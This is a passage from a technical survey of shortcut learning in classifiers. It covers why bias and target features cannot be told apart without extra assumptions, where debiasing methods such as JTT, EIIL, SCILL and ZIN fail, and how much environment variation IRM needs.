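### What the theorem covers

The general theorem applies when the label depends only on the target features and independent noise, the image determines both the target features and the bias, and the bias occurs together with the label. Under these conditions, some other process produces exactly the same distribution of images and labels but has a different set of target features, which includes at least part of the original bias.

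The proof constructs this process by reversing the roles of the two features. With $X_t$ for the target and $X_b$ for the bias:

1. Draw $X_b$ from its own distribution and treat it as the new target.
2. Draw the label from $P(Y\mid X_b)$, using a new source of random noise.
3. Draw $X_t$ from $P(X_t\mid Y,X_b)$ and treat it as the new bias.

The result is the original distribution, because

$$P(X_b)\,P(Y\mid X_b)\,P(X_t\mid Y,X_b)=P(X_t,X_b,Y)$$

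More data cannot help, because the proof holds even when the whole distribution is known. The definition of a shortcut raises the same difficulty. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* notes that the field has no unified formal definition. One definition it lists calls a feature a shortcut if it fails when the distribution changes, and another calls it a shortcut if its link to the label is not causal. Both depend on facts that the training distribution alone does not contain.

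The theorem shows that methods without bias labels need an assumption, but a method can still succeed wherever its assumption holds. Lin and colleagues attribute the good results of LfF, JTT and EIIL to a first model that relies mainly on the bias.

A simple assumption can be enough to distinguish the target from the bias without bias labels. If a developer assumes that the target determines every label exactly, the background in Waterbirds cannot be the target, because it predicts the wrong label for 240 training images. A classifier without errors would have to rely on the bird in those images. This argument fails if some labels are wrong, or if no images conflict with the bias. Even when it holds, a real network can still memorise the 240 exceptions.

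Outside information can also distinguish between the two explanations. *BiasEdit* uses class names and pretrained models, while JTT uses bias labels in the validation set. Zheng and colleagues say these labels are still needed to specify which biases to address.

### Four assumptions and how they break

LfF, JTT and most other methods that use errors or early losses assume that **the network learns the bias first**. This assumption fails in the example where colour is the target. An early-stopped network learns colour and is right in 85% of cases, so its errors are the 15% of samples whose noisy labels contradict their colour. Giving these samples a weight of $0.85/0.15\approx5.7$ makes colour useless for predicting the label, while shape still agrees with the label in 75% of cases. The final network therefore learns shape, which is the bias, and scores 10% at test time. With clean labels,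 the first network would make no mistakes and the weights would do no harm.

ReBias and the product of experts with a weak learner both assume that the restricted model captures the bias and little else. Suppose the task is to distinguish striped from dotted cloth, and most striped samples are shirts while most dotted ones are trousers. A network with a small receptive field recognises the pattern but not the garment's outline, so it captures the target and misses the bias. ReBias then penalises the main network for using the pattern. In a product of experts, the main network has little reason to learn the pattern, because the restricted model already predicts the label from it. The linear lemma behind ReBias describes when two functions are independent, but it doesn't show that the restricted one has captured the bias.

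**Conflicting samples lie far from the centre of their class.** NSF, the method in *Let Samples Speak*, treats a sample as conflicting if it lies closer to the centre of the other class. Its theory uses a bird feature of strength 1 and a background feature of strength $B$. Let $B=0.5$ and let 95% of the samples be aligned, but suppose also that 5% of birds look like the other kind. With $a$ for the background, $t$ for the bird's appearance and $y$ for the label, all coded as ±1, the score becomes

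$$d(x)=-4\,\big[0.225\,ay+0.9\,ty\big]$$

The method counts an ordinary bird on the wrong background as aligned, because it scores −2.7, and an unusual-looking bird on the right background as conflicting, because it scores +2.7. The samples it counts as conflicting therefore include all the unusual birds and none of the ordinary birds on the wrong background, which are the ones the developer is looking for.

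**Some methods assume that bias and target can be separated.** Feature swapping assumes that each fits into its own vector, and DeNetDM's depth result assumes that the bias has the lower rank. A grey beard in a portrait is evidence of both age and gender, so it belongs in both vectors, and no swap can change the evidence about gender while keeping the evidence about age.

Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, identify a limit that applies even when the image shows both attributes clearly. If the label $Y$ and an attribute $A$ are dependent, a representation $Z$ cannot in general keep all the information about $Y$ and remove all the information about $A$. When $Z$ determines $Y$,

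$$I(A;Z)\ge I(A;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. For two equally common classes with 95% alignment, the right-hand side is 0.71 bits out of a possible 1. A representation that describes only the bird therefore still carries 0.71 bits of information about the background. The marginal HSIC penalty runs into this limit, but the conditional one does not.

### How well errors identify conflicting samples

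Recent theory examines the first assumption more closely. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate what the errors of a biased first model should contain. Let $\rho$ be the share of aligned samples, and suppose that the model predicts the class that goes with the bias in all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases, on aligned and conflicting samples alike. The share of conflicting samples among its errors is then

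$$P(\text{conflicting}\mid\text{error})=\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho=0.95$, as in Waterbirds, and $\epsilon=0.02$, 72% of the samples in the error set conflict with the bias, about fourteen times their share of the training data. This percentage depends strongly on how rare conflicting samples are. With $\rho=0.995$ and the same $\epsilon$, it falls to 20%, and $\epsilon$ would have to be about 0.002 to bring it back to 72%.

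The formula is Bayes' rule, so whether it applies here depends on the assumption about $\epsilon$. JTT's error set on Waterbirds does not fit that assumption well. With $\epsilon=0.02$, the first model should misclassify 98% of both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, but the shares reported by Liu and colleagues imply that it misclassified about 88% and 38%, respectively. The two rates differ because the early-stopped model predicted landbird, the more common class, more readily.

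Garg and colleagues use the errors to build a tree of classifiers. After each round of training, samples that the network classifies correctly go to an "easy" branch and the others go to a "hard" branch. Each branch gets its own output. On Waterbirds, the hard branches received 82% of landbirds on water and 74% of waterbirds on land. The method used no group labels for training or tuning, and its worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA.

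They acknowledge that the method fails to isolate the conflicting groups if those groups' features are easy to learn. Severe class imbalance can also fill a hard branch with misclassified samples from a large, easy class. Their theorem covers only the contents of the error set, and even well-chosen weights can lose their effect on a large network during long training.

### When inferred groups are good enough

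EIIL uses errors to form groups rather than to set weights. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions that such groups must meet.

*Falsity exposure* requires every predictive aspect of the bias to change its relation to the label between groups. Formally, if some function $h$ of the bias features $X_b$ satisfies

$$P(Y\mid h(X_b),g)=P(Y\mid h(X_b),g')\quad\text{for all groups } g,g'$$

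then $h(X_b)$ must carry no information about $Y$ at all. Otherwise, invariant learning will treat it as a legitimate feature.

Splitting samples by the reference model's errors can violate this condition when there are two biases. Suppose colour agrees with the label 90% of the time and a small patch agrees 80% of the time, independently of each other within each class. When the two disagree, the best biased model follows colour, so it misclassifies exactly the samples whose colour disagrees with the label. The patch agrees with the label 80% of the time in both groups, so invariant learning keeps it.

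*Label balance* requires the classes to have the same proportions in every group. In MultiNLI, the ratio of one class to another was 2.87 in one of EIIL's groups and 0.17 in the other. Between these two classes, a legitimate feature that triples the odds of the first would imply a 90% probability of that class in the first group and 34% in the second, so a method that looks for stable relations would reject the feature.

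Chen and colleagues designed SCILL to meet both conditions. It divides the samples into groups with similar predictions from a biased reference model, and keeps dividing until the predictions carry little information about the label within a group. It then weights each sample with label $y$ in group $g$ by $P(Y=y)/P(Y=y\mid g)$ to balance the classes. If the reference model uses only the bias and predicts as well as the bias allows, the best classifier under SCILL's objective is independent of the bias within each class, which is the same condition as in conditional HSIC.

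They tested it on digits with a colour bias and a patch bias, where 25% label noise limits a shape-only classifier to 75% accuracy. The table gives results with the IRM penalty.

| Method | Tuned on data with the training bias | Tuned on data from the test distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.6% | 54.5% |
| EIIL | 50.6% | 63.6% |
| SCILL | 62.5% | 67.5% |
| SCILL with the true biases as reference | 61.1% | 70.2% |

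EIIL improves on ordinary training only if the developer can tune it on unbiased data. Without such data, SCILL does much better but still falls well short of 75%.

On HANS, the language test for reliance on shared words, SCILL scored 69.1%, compared with 65.4% for EIIL and 64.9% for ordinary training. Removing the class weights lowered SCILL to 64.3%. Adding class weights to EIIL did not help, so both conditions seem to matter. The reference model in this test used hand-designed syntactic features, which required knowing what kind of bias to expect.

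The theory assumes that target and bias are independent within each class, which Chen and colleagues call their main limitation. A grey beard would violate this assumption if it counted as part of the bias, because it is still related to visible age among older people.

Smaller groups do not necessarily expose the bias. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (2023) analyses REx, a method that penalises differences in average loss between groups, called environments. When every environment contains a single sample, REx has at least a one-in-four chance of failing to identify the invariant feature.

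Inferred groups may also be wrong. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) inferred groups with SpRAy, which clusters explanations of a network's predictions. The inferred labels were considerably less accurate on several datasets than on the simplest one, and correction methods usually worked less well with inferred labels than with true labels.

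### Using other information about each sample

Many datasets come with information that is neither a class label nor a bias label, such as the time and place of a photograph. Lin and colleagues use such auxiliary information $Z$ to infer environments. Their method, ZIN, trains a function $\rho(Z)$ that assigns samples to $K$ environments. It also trains a main classifier $f$ and a separate classifier $f_k$ for each environment, all on the same features $\Phi$:

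$$\min_{f,\Phi}\;\max_{\rho,\,f_1,\dots,f_K}\;R(f,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(f,\Phi)-R_k(f_k,\Phi)\big]$$

$R$ is the average loss over all samples, and $R_k$ is the part from environment $k$. The bracket is positive if a specialised classifier beats the shared one in that environment, which means the features relate to the label differently there. Maximising over $\rho$ selects the division with the largest such differences, and minimising over $\Phi$ removes the features that cause them.

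The method finds the target features under two conditions, where $H$ is conditional entropy:

- No division based on $Z$ adds information about the label once the target is known: $H(Y\mid X_t,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_t)$ for every $\rho$.
- For each bias feature, some division does add information: $H(Y\mid X_b)-H(Y\mid X_b,\rho(Z))\ge C$ for some $\rho$ and a constant $C>0$.

In the two-feature example with shape as the target, knowing the environment adds no information about the label beyond what shape provides. It adds 0.014 bits beyond what colour provides, so the second condition barely holds. The penalty therefore needs a large $\lambda$ and accurate estimates of the loss.

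Both conditions are also necessary. The method discards target features if the first fails and keeps bias features if the second fails. The proofs cover selecting features from a given list and extend to linear combinations. Lin and colleagues give no guarantee for deep networks that learn their own features.

The first condition rules out dividing the samples by an arbitrary function of image and label. For example, putting each class in its own environment would reveal the label completely, so even the target would look unstable. EIIL assigns each sample freely, so it can in principle produce such a division, although on CMNIST it happens to produce a good one.

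The choice of auxiliary information also affects the results. Lin and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise types of land cover from satellite data and tested them on Africa, which was not in the training data. Ordinary training scored 58.3%, ZIN with location 66.1% and ZIN with climate data 62.5%. Climate directly helps predict vegetation, which violates the first condition. EIIL scored 64.8% without any auxiliary information, so ZIN's advantage here is small.

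In an experiment on CelebA, networks learned to recognise smiling, with gender as the bias, and ZIN also received other facial attributes such as youth, blond hair and eyeglasses. The lowest accuracy over the test environments was 47.6% with ordinary training, 47.6% for ZIN with one attribute, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%. But someone had to label these seven attributes in every image, so in this case auxiliary information takes hardly less work to collect than bias labels, although nobody has to identify gender as the bias.

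### Limits that remain when environments are known

Environment labels do not guarantee success either. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains that IRM does not need the shortcut to be labelled or easy to learn, but does need the shortcut's relationship to the target to vary between environments. If colour agreed with the label 85% of the time in both environments of the first process, IRM would not favour shape over colour.

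Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, calculate how much variation is necessary in a model with normally distributed features and linear relations. In environment $e$, the bias features are

$$X_b^{(e)}=\mu^{(e)}Y+\text{noise}$$

and $\gamma$ measures how much $\mu^{(e)}$ differs between environments. If it doesn't differ at all, no amount of data can identify the target features. If it differs in every direction of the bias features, the number of samples needed per environment is proportional to

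$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where $d$ is the total number of feature dimensions, $k$ the number that belong to the target, and $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of environments. Halving the difference between environments quadruples the number of samples needed, so a few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones. Varying every direction independently takes at least $d-k+1$ environments, although fewer may suffice if the bias has a simpler structure.

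Fast algorithms may also fail to find the target even when the data contain enough information to identify it. Zhou and colleagues construct datasets on which an exhaustive search finds the target from a moderate number of samples, but every algorithm with a practical running time fails. This result assumes, without proof, that a related search problem is hard, and it concerns the worst case. On synthetic data with 20 features, 4 of them belonging to the target, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search.

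Their experiments on photographs are weaker evidence for the theory. On Waterbirds, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 74% in the "low diversity" setting to 86% in the "high diversity" setting. But the second setting also had a much weaker bias, and ordinary training, which does not use the environments, rose even more, from 68% to 84%.
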